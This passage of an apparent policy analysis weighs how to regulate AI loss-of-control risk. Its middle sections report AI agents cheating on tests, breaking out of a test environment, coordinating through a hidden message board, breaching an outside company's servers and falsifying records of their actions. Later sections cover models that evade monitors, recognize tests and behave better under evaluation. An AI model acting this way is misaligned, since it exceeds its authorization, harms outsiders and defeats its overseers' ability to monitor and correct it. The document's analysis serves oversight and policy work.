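If *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.05 and *C* = 1, waiting costs 0.005*H* + 0.095, which is less than 1 only if *H* is below 181. If the rule cost $1 trillion, waiting would be cheaper for any harm below $181 trillion, or about a year and a half of world output. This limit changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Chance the danger is real (*p*) | Chance it strikes while we wait (*q*) | Waiting is cheaper if the harm is below |
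|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 181 times the cost of the rule |
| 1% | 5% | 1,981 times |
| 50% | 5% | 21 times |
| 10% | 1% | 901 times |
| 10% | 50% | 19 times |

These probabilities are invented, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to them in full. The same calculation can also show how small a probability would have to be before waiting made sense. If the harm were a million times as large as the burden of the rule and *q* were still 5%, acting would be better than waiting unless *p* was below about 1 in 50,000. Human extinction could easily be that bad on many valuations. But this reasoning would justify banning almost anything that someone could connect to extinction, and it leaves out catastrophes that AI might prevent.

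The model also rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that waiting one period reveals whether the danger is real. If the evidence never becomes clear, the government may keep waiting. If the danger is real, a 5% risk of disaster in each period adds up to a 40% risk over ten periods.

Second, it assumes that the rule works perfectly, which the two sides dispute. If a rule would prevent the harm only one time in ten, and a real danger will strike eventually unless something prevents it, the case for acting now becomes ten times weaker. Waiting then costs less for any harm up to 1,810 times the cost of the rule.

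The result changes more if waiting leads to a better rule. Suppose a rule adopted today has a 50% chance of preventing a real danger, while one adopted after a period of study has a 60% chance. If there is a 5% chance that the disaster happens before the later rule is adopted, waiting gives a 57% chance of protection (0.95 × 0.6), which is better than acting now. Because this is true however large the harm is, it is the best argument for patience even among people who take extinction seriously.

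The argument for waiting fails, however, if a government can adopt the weaker rule now and replace it with the better one later. The combined chance of protection is then 59.5%, because the weaker rule gives some protection during the wait. For a very large harm, the extra 2.5 percentage points would easily justify the expense of adopting the rule early. The argument therefore depends heavily on Winter and Bullock's claim that early regulation is hard to change, which would mean that a bad rule could prevent a good one from being adopted later. Their argument is weaker if the early rule has an expiry date or an agency can revise it.

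The model also gives a rough value for preparation. Suppose the harm is 100 times the cost of the rule, so that waiting costs 0.595 in the original example. If better reporting and more staff helped the government recognize the danger sooner and halved *q*, waiting would cost about 0.35. Preparation would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than about a quarter as much as the rule. It would be worth even more if it also improved the rule.

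### Responses to the incidents of summer 2026

In a September essay in AI as Normal Technology, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained how the evidence had changed their views on safety. They kept their general framework. They agreed with computer security specialists that OpenAI had taken inadequate precautions, and argued that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they also wrote that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will need investment in research, practical tools and changes to how AI companies operate.

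In their original essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would be too unreliable to make business sense. Now they want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also propose standards for how AI companies organize themselves, which they see as a key way to "pace the frontier". They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest enough. They are still far from supporting a ban, but they now put more of the burden on developers than they did when they emphasized defenses elsewhere in society.

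Winter's later work also goes further than *Radical Optionality*, though that may not reflect a change of mind. He contributed to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which raised the idea of a speed limit. That is consistent with what he and Bullock had already written in April, that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. He was also one of 22 people who worked on the later paper, and he may not agree with every suggestion in it.

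Other skeptics conceded less. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in the Breakthrough Journal, is by writers who spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe. They see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but they take the attack seriously because software can do terrible damage without any will of its own. They expect the necessary measures to be more familiar and less sweeping than people who predict AI catastrophe believe.

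The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argues that the same events were reason enough to regulate aggressively. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is as subjective as any other estimate of the risk. More importantly, she isn't sure that anyone will get such a clear signal again before it is too late, because future swarms may hide their tracks better and companies may conceal the problem.

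## Whether rules must cover training and internal use

A developer can conceal a warning like the Hugging Face attack because the events leading up to it happen on the developer's own computers. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a law triggered by release would not have applied to it. How much this gap matters depends on when people might lose control of an AI system, which could be after customers start using it or earlier, while the developer is training it, testing it or using it internally.

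The case for regulating release, rather than training or internal use, is that release exposes a model to millions of strangers, some of whom want to do harm. Before then, only a few trained people use it, and they can switch it off. A court can also establish the date of a release. Rules on the earlier stages would burden a lot of harmless research, because a developer runs many experiments for every model it sells. Testers sometimes have to turn safeguards off to find out the worst a model can do, and if the law made that slow or risky, companies might test less.

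These arguments leave out models that act on their own, which can do harm from wherever they run, even when nobody is using them. Strict release rules could even add to the danger. If permission to sell a model took a year, its developer would have a reason to keep the model in-house and use it to build the next one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The trouble began two months before the attack, on May 8, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task during a training run. The task involved a spreadsheet that depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, and at one point it tried to get onto the internet through an internal store of software packages. It failed, but four days later another agent left a note in the same store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, partly with the help of these notes, agents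 had reached the internet. This account comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant these findings were. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed testing on July 7.

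In ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on those tasks rebuilt the message board on July 8. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

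On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. By the next day, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers by exploiting previously unknown security flaws. They eventually reached 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

Their apparent motive was to pass the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scoring program would check their method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

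OpenAI did not discover any of this until July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The outside investigation has limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis only of the events of July 7 to 13. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, could not run the unreleased model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them.

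Models from developers other than OpenAI have also broken out of tests. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

### What the breaches show

The breaches show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and had no part in the test. In the July case, the behavior also seems to have developed during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that cheating and unauthorized messages between agents both became more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating.

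A test of the finished product could easily have missed the problem. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The company's own testers used the model without these safeguards, so an agency that approved products would have examined a safer arrangement than the one they used.

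Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gives a more modest account in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), in which the system did what it was told. OpenAI had asked for hacking, but its instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw in each program, and many agents acknowledged in their logged reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One of them stopped because it had no authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took that as permission. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of those using the board at the height of the attack joined in.

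None of this was a lasting loss of control. On Apollo Research's scale it probably counts as a deviation, the mildest of the three bands. The agents' activity fell sharply once many of their test runs ended, and OpenAI began stopping the rest on July 19. It could shut the models down because they were still running on its own computers. The reports also show no sign that the agents wanted to escape human authority for its own sake. The agents did learn to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain examples. The examples investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring program rather than people. That is only mildly reassuring, because a false record that fools a scoring program may also fool a human reader.

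### How internal use could lead to a loss of control

An agent that writes code and runs experiments for its developer may be able to change the systems that train its successor and those meant to catch its mistakes. If the agent is flawed, it could pass on its flaws and weaken the tests that would have revealed them. An agent used by a customer normally doesn't have this access.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this danger with methods from aviation and nuclear safety. They modeled a coding agent inside a generic frontier company based on developers' public documents. They assumed the company restricted the agent's access, monitored its work and required people to review its code. They asked how people could still lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time.

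A shutdown command may arrive too late because the evidence sits in a queue or the person who sees it needs someone else's approval. The events of June and July closely resembled this scenario, as OpenAI had an alert three weeks before it began stopping the runs.

Controls can also weaken without anything breaking. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alarms that never seem to detect anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety, and they happen together because the same pressure to work faster causes them. A new model can suddenly make the monitoring out of date. Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, so they tend to check whether the code does what the agent claims instead of judging it independently. As agents write more of the company's tests and documentation, their mistakes become part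 of the standard people use to judge later work.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for who is in charge. The public documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail but are vague about who sets the policies behind them. They name someone who can approve wider use of a model early, but nobody with the authority to restrict its use. The study covers only what developers have published, so such a person may exist inside each company. It identifies ways that control could fail but cannot show how often these failures occur.

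These failures develop over months, so a single inspection before release would miss most of them. The study recommends that developers regularly report figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of exceptions to access rules, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. An auditor would see the full data, and the public would see a redacted version. Such a rule would cover internal use without requiring permission for each experiment.

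The path from there to an existential catastrophe is longer and more speculative. Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, so much capability and access that a single malfunction could set off a disaster. People might create that state by giving a useful agent a little more access each month, or the agent might take the access itself, as the July agents did to a considerable extent. Whether a company could reach that state before releasing a model is still a matter of judgment, but reaching it doesn't require a release.

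### What should trigger a legal duty

A legislature that wants to cover the earlier stages needs something other than release to bring its law into effect.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as Biometric Update describes it, combines a compute threshold with a release trigger. The threshold could apply much earlier than release, because developers plan large training runs in advance and can estimate the computation before they start. Compute is easier to check before a model exists than any other common trigger.

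The usual estimate for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are fragments of text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

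6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

That is just above the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Training the same model on 20% fewer tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, probably with little loss of ability. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters on each token. If this one used a tenth of them, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

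Better training methods make the threshold less effective each year. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

SB 53 counts later rounds of training, including reinforcement learning, toward its threshold, but not the computation a model uses while it works. That omission matters because a model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If 1,200 agents based on the dense model each produced 10 million tokens, they would use 2.4 × 10^22 operations, a five-thousandth of what it took to train the model. OpenAI has not published the size of its research model, so these figures are only illustrative. But the company says that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the July attack, and a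 training threshold does not limit how long an agent may run.

A trigger based on the developer's size avoids these calculations. Once a company is large enough, the law can cover everything it does with AI, including experiments it never intends to sell. Revenue is a poor measure of size, as the case of Safe Superintelligence shows. Spending on AI is a better measure, but it would still miss a small company that starts with someone else's published model and spends little to make it more dangerous.

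Measured capability tracks the danger most closely. A law could require stronger precautions once a model can break into well-defended computers or do a researcher's job. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so developers would have to pause and test during training, and the law would depend on the quality of the tests. The ChatGPT comparison also shows that a model's behavior can change greatly with the software around it, so a regulator would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

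A less common option is to regulate what a developer allows a model to do. Apollo Research argues that officials can act on a system's setting, tools and permissions even while the science of measuring its abilities is immature. A law could apply, for example, when a developer lets a model change training code or run for days without supervision. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to improve the next one is one such rule. Such a rule would be hard to enforce from outside because a company can change an agent's permissions in seconds, but an auditor could check the access logs.

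The most workable approach is probably to identify the few developers that matter by their spending or computation, and then base their duties on what they let their models do. This uses each measure only for what it does well.

### Laws that already cover internal use

California's SB 53 goes furthest among the American laws in force. Its duties can begin when a developer starts training a model that it expects to pass the threshold. Large developers must cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety plans and send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The summaries are not public, and Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from the published documents who in a company was supposed to prepare them.

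The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which can happen during training. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to assess risks throughout development. But the act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also says that the duties on models should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if no product depends on it and it does not affect people's rights. The act might therefore not have covered the model behind the July attack.

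No US federal statute covers internal use, and the president's June 2026 order concerns only voluntary testing before release. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the bill's emergency orders would cover internal use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill from Lieu and Moran, is dated July 13 on Lieu's website, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That timing may explain why the bill fits the attack so badly, though *Reason* reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to it.

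Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown but could not carry it out itself. The company would do that, and officials would then check that it had, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. The bill requires the response to be proportionate, so an order could begin with slowing a model down or disabling one ability.

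Preserving the ability to shut a model down would require different things at each stage.

| Stage | What staff must be able to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Halt the run, save the latest version and cut off the model's tools | Stopping wastes expensive chip time, so staff may hesitate over a doubtful alert |
| Testing | Stop every copy at once and cancel any credentials the agents have obtained | Agents may have left programs running on other companies' computers |
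| Internal use | Switch to an older model and undo changes made by the suspended one | The model may have written part of the monitoring or shutdown software |
| After release | Cut off customers or move them to a backup | Hospitals or power companies may depend on the model |
| After publication or theft of the weights | Find and stop every copy | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |

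The bill never mentions training, and it covers a company only if the company sells access to a model that was expensive to develop. But once a company is covered, the shutdown duties apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model if it cost enough to develop. A company's lawyers would argue that the duties apply only to the product it sells. Homeland Security could settle part of this by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

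The department could not remove the exclusion for structured testing in the same way, because the exclusion is part of the definition of an incident. The bill says red-teaming, or adversarial testing, takes place in a controlled environment. The department could therefore argue that the July agents left the test when they broke into another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on ExploitGym. Congress could prevent this dispute by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

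The emergency power also starts late. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the department could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text the department must first determine that an incident has occurred. Some incidents involve no injury, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor, so an order could still come before a disaster. But the department would usually depend on the company to report the incident, and the company would have 15 days to do so. If the 15 days had started with OpenAI's alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

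Thierer doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and on this timetable he is right. He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and do no more. That would be a loss if they would otherwise have competed to be safer, but OpenAI's experience gives little reason to think they would. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in committee in late November.

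OpenAI had the ability to stop the July agents but lacked the monitoring and procedures to use it in time. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When the most serious alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even that may be slow, because if 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 126,000 in half an hour. The company says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

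These are OpenAI's own rules, and it can relax them. Congress could make similar rules binding by requiring large developers to monitor their models during training, testing and internal use, and to name a person who must stop a run when a serious alert goes unexplained.

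## Whether the risk can be measured well enough to regulate

Once a developer has stopped a run, someone has to decide when it can safely continue. Most proposals for regulating AI depend on similar decisions. An authority that approves models needs a test that a model can fail. A verifier who judges whether a safety plan is good enough needs one too, as would any body with the power to lift a ban on superintelligence. Liability requires a test only when someone sues, and measures such as patching hospital computers don't require one.

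People who agree that no adequate test exists still draw opposite conclusions. Supporters of a ban say nobody should build AI systems that can't be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should not restrict people based on probabilities that nobody can justify. OpenAI's position assumes that measurement will be good enough. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory "capability-based" national rules, which would need an agreed way to measure capability.

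### Three arguments for safety

The leading candidate for a test is the safety case, a structured argument of the kind aircraft makers already submit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model may be safe on an isolated computer but unsafe if it has a bank's passwords.

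For loss of control, a developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain it, or that its behavior can be trusted. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review that miclchen wrote with an AI model, describes what each argument has relied on so far.

Inability is the simplest to argue. Testers give the model tasks that a loss of control would require, such as copying itself to another computer, and its failures are the evidence. METR, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, relied mainly on this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 40 minutes, a measure called the 50% time horizon. METR considered that far too short for the model to automate AI research or keep itself running outside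 the company.

The argument weakens as models improve. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and time horizons have recently doubled roughly every four months. Testers can also underestimate a model, because one that fails a test might have passed with a better prompt or better tools.

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm can argue instead that its safeguards would stop the model. To test this, one team looks for ways a hostile model could cause an unacceptable outcome, and may train a model to carry them out. Another team designs monitoring and restrictions to prevent it. The estimate of safety is the chance that the best attack succeeds, so weak attackers make the safeguards look safer than they are. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 got a covert task past the monitor 18% of the time, and 46% when the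 monitor had no access to the model's working notes. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents caught every attempt in a sabotage exercise, but the company called the exercise "unrealistically easy". It also said it couldn't confidently estimate how often the monitor missed misbehavior in real use, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

The most ambitious safety argument is that a model would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. This requires evidence about the model's goals, including how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. Anthropic has claimed only moderate confidence that its model Opus 4 has no consistent dangerous goals.

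OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains how the company combines these arguments. During training, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet fully trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. As the model gains wider access in deployment, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important. The company therefore has to rely more on the argument from alignment, the least mature of the arguments, just as the model gets more opportunities to do harm.

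### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

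Under the principles OpenAI proposed for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each training run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

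An individual veto is a strong rule for a company to set itself, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. Congress could give the same power to outsiders, such as the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, but they would need to know how much evidence is enough. OpenAI has suggested that international standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports, but nobody has agreed on them yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that regulators would need the capacity to review safety cases, and that nobody knew how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems. OpenAI's cautious wording two years later suggests that the problem of assuring safety remains.

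### When a model cheats

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
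|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Suppose a law applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. The law would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if the regulator counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, but it would if the regulator discarded those attempts or counted them as successes.

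It isn't obvious which method a regulator should choose. A model that steals the answer to a programming problem hasn't shown that it can program, but stealing the answer is also a skill, and it matters more for loss of control than programming ability does. Two weeks after METR published its results, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were among the agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. METR's tests had revealed a relevant tendency, though they didn't produce a reliable number.

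METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment was reasonable, but a legislature could not easily turn it into a pass mark.

METR found the misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably notice worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning makes sense for an investigator but is hard to use in a law, because a very good result could mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding misbehavior. METR says that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide.

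METR's own access came with conditions, including OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When a model recognizes a test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models can also recognize tests, even if nobody programs them to.

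Some models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. According to miclchen's review, GLM-5 was less likely to attempt blackmail and similar misconduct when it remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in other models, misbehavior sometimes increased. Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in 58% of the scenarios Apollo gave it.

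The more often a model recognizes tests, the further its measured rate of misbehavior falls below the true rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fraction *r* of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 2% × (1 − *r*). If it recognizes 58% of them, they will measure 0.84%, which is too low but still a useful warning. If it recognizes 99%, they will measure 0.02%, a hundredth of the true rate.

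OpenAI's September guidelines include a sensible precaution against this. Developers should track whether models recognize tests and should set blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the precaution doesn't apply to deployment. Tracking also misses any model that recognizes a test without showing it.

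European regulators responded to the emissions scandal by requiring tests on real roads as well as in laboratories. OpenAI has tried something similar by building tests from anonymized past conversations with users, and its models recognize these as tests much less often. OpenAI also recommends that tests match the length and variety of real work, and it has built new ones from failures it observed. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated AI company that models could not reliably distinguish from real use, although the tasks themselves could still reveal that it was a test. These methods work well for faults that occur in ordinary use, but there are no past examples of permanent loss of control for testers to draw on.

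Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal some of what its actions don't show, but this is becoming harder too. OpenAI has reported this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, and its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) describes it as a general trend as models grow more capable.

### Perplexity as a measure

That statement proposes a series of capability thresholds and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

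Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, while a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers can calculate it throughout training. The model doesn't have to complete a task, so it has fewer opportunities to cheat.

But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures the company published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator could make the values comparable and verifiable by testing every model on the same secret text, but that still wouldn't capture the gains from reasoning. OpenAI has not proposed a value for any threshold, and it says that applying the standards will inevitably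 require some judgment.

Even an excellent measure of ability would leave out what a model tends to do with it.

### One score for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, a paper from November, tried to measure both. They divided the danger into misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They used 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of these factors, gave each factor a score from 0 to 1 and multiplied the results:

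loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

Because the factors are multiplied, a very low value for any one of them keeps the whole score low. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.112. The 13 models in the study scored between about 0.06 and 0.17.

To test whether the score predicted anything, the team ran the models through 400 simulated cases. The cases covered four kinds of danger, such as agents cooperating to get around restrictions, with five scenarios for each kind and 20 variations of each scenario. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful goal and a monitor running on an older model, GPT-4.1, did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. When the researchers compared individual models in individual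 scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57.

These results are more informative than alarming anecdotes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, so capability alone did not explain the danger. The team also used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to correct the weaknesses the tests had found, which reduced its failure rate from 32% to 25% with little loss of general ability.

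A legal threshold would need much stronger evidence. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even that range assumes the models are independent, but five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The correlation of 0.57 means the score accounts for only about a third of the variation between individual results. The only OpenAI model in the study is GPT-5.2, so its results are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

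The simulations also favored the score, because the researchers built each scenario from one aspect each of motive, capability and evasion, the kinds of failure the score was designed to describe. In one example, the agent had instructions to archive a dangerous piece of code in a hidden location. Agents that did so may have been obeying bad instructions rather than pursuing their own goal. The July agents, by contrast, had no instruction to attack Hugging Face. Some of the 29 tasks are also odd measures of danger. For example, a model scores higher for curiosity, which counts as a misaligned motive, if it asks a user to clarify an ambiguous question.

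Better simulations would still leave a regulator unsure where to set the limit. A correlation shows whether models with higher scores fail more often, but not how often they would fail outside the simulation. If every model failed ten times as often in real use, the correlation would be the same. A regulator who set the limit at 0.15 would have no evidence that a model scoring 0.14 was safe.

A model could also get below the threshold by hiding its motives. Suppose the model in the earlier example recognized the tests of motive and behaved well enough to lower that factor from 0.4 to 0.1. Its overall score would fall from 0.112 to 0.028, well below the score of any model in the study. Developers would also have an incentive to train their models on the 29 tasks.

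Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score only in simulations, and they want to test it in more realistic ones. Regulators could already use it to decide which models an auditor should examine first, since a mistake would waste some of the auditor's time. Using it to set a legal threshold would be riskier because a mistake could let a dangerous model through.

### What research could and could not settle

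*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management, from setting objectives to reducing the risk. It distinguishes problems on which scientists lack a consensus, problems that arise because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems that persist because companies don't apply what they already know. As an example of the third kind, most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, though they could do so without any new scientific discovery.

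A legislator also needs to know which gaps would remain however much money the government spent on research.

| Gap | What could close it |
|---|---|
| Companies don't list foreseeable misuses | Enforcement of existing good practice |
| Nobody knows how often monitors miss misbehavior in real use | Large exercises with realistic, deliberately planted sabotage |
| Models recognize tests | More realistic tests and better ways to examine a model's internal workings |
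| Companies' results aren't comparable | Common tests run by a public body |
| Nobody knows how often a given test result would precede a permanent loss of control | Indirect evidence could narrow the uncertainty, but there are no past cases to count |
| People disagree about how much risk is acceptable | A political decision |

Research could make good progress on the first four, although models may improve at recognizing tests as fast as researchers improve the tests. The fifth is another example of Weinberg's trans-science. Apollo Research argues that nobody could credibly verify complete safety, because that would mean ruling out every unknown way a system might fail during its working life. No complex technology has met that standard. Ziosi and colleagues warn that lists like theirs may show few problems in a subject because people don't yet understand it well enough to describe what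 is wrong.

Regulating only what people can already measure would leave out much of the danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required a risk to be measurable, among other criteria, before the company would track it formally. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement qualified. Acting independently for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, self-replicating and undermining safeguards did not yet meet the criteria, so OpenAI put them in a separate research category. A law with the same criteria would have covered several ways to misuse a model but few of the abilities a model would need to escape control.

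### Regulation by safety margin

Engineers can answer that they have never needed to count disasters to prevent them. Aviation rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. When Airbus tested the A380's wing in 2006, it broke slightly short of that limit, and the company had to strengthen it. The test gave a clear result, and nobody had to estimate how often wings break in flight.

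AI law could set design requirements too. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models in virtual machines on an isolated network, without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. A law could require these precautions, and an inspector could check the network connections without knowing the probability of extinction. Apollo Research proposes giving a system only the tools and permissions it needs for its task, and taking particular care in high-stakes settings, including AI research. Unlike compute thresholds, these requirements apply directly to what a model can access.

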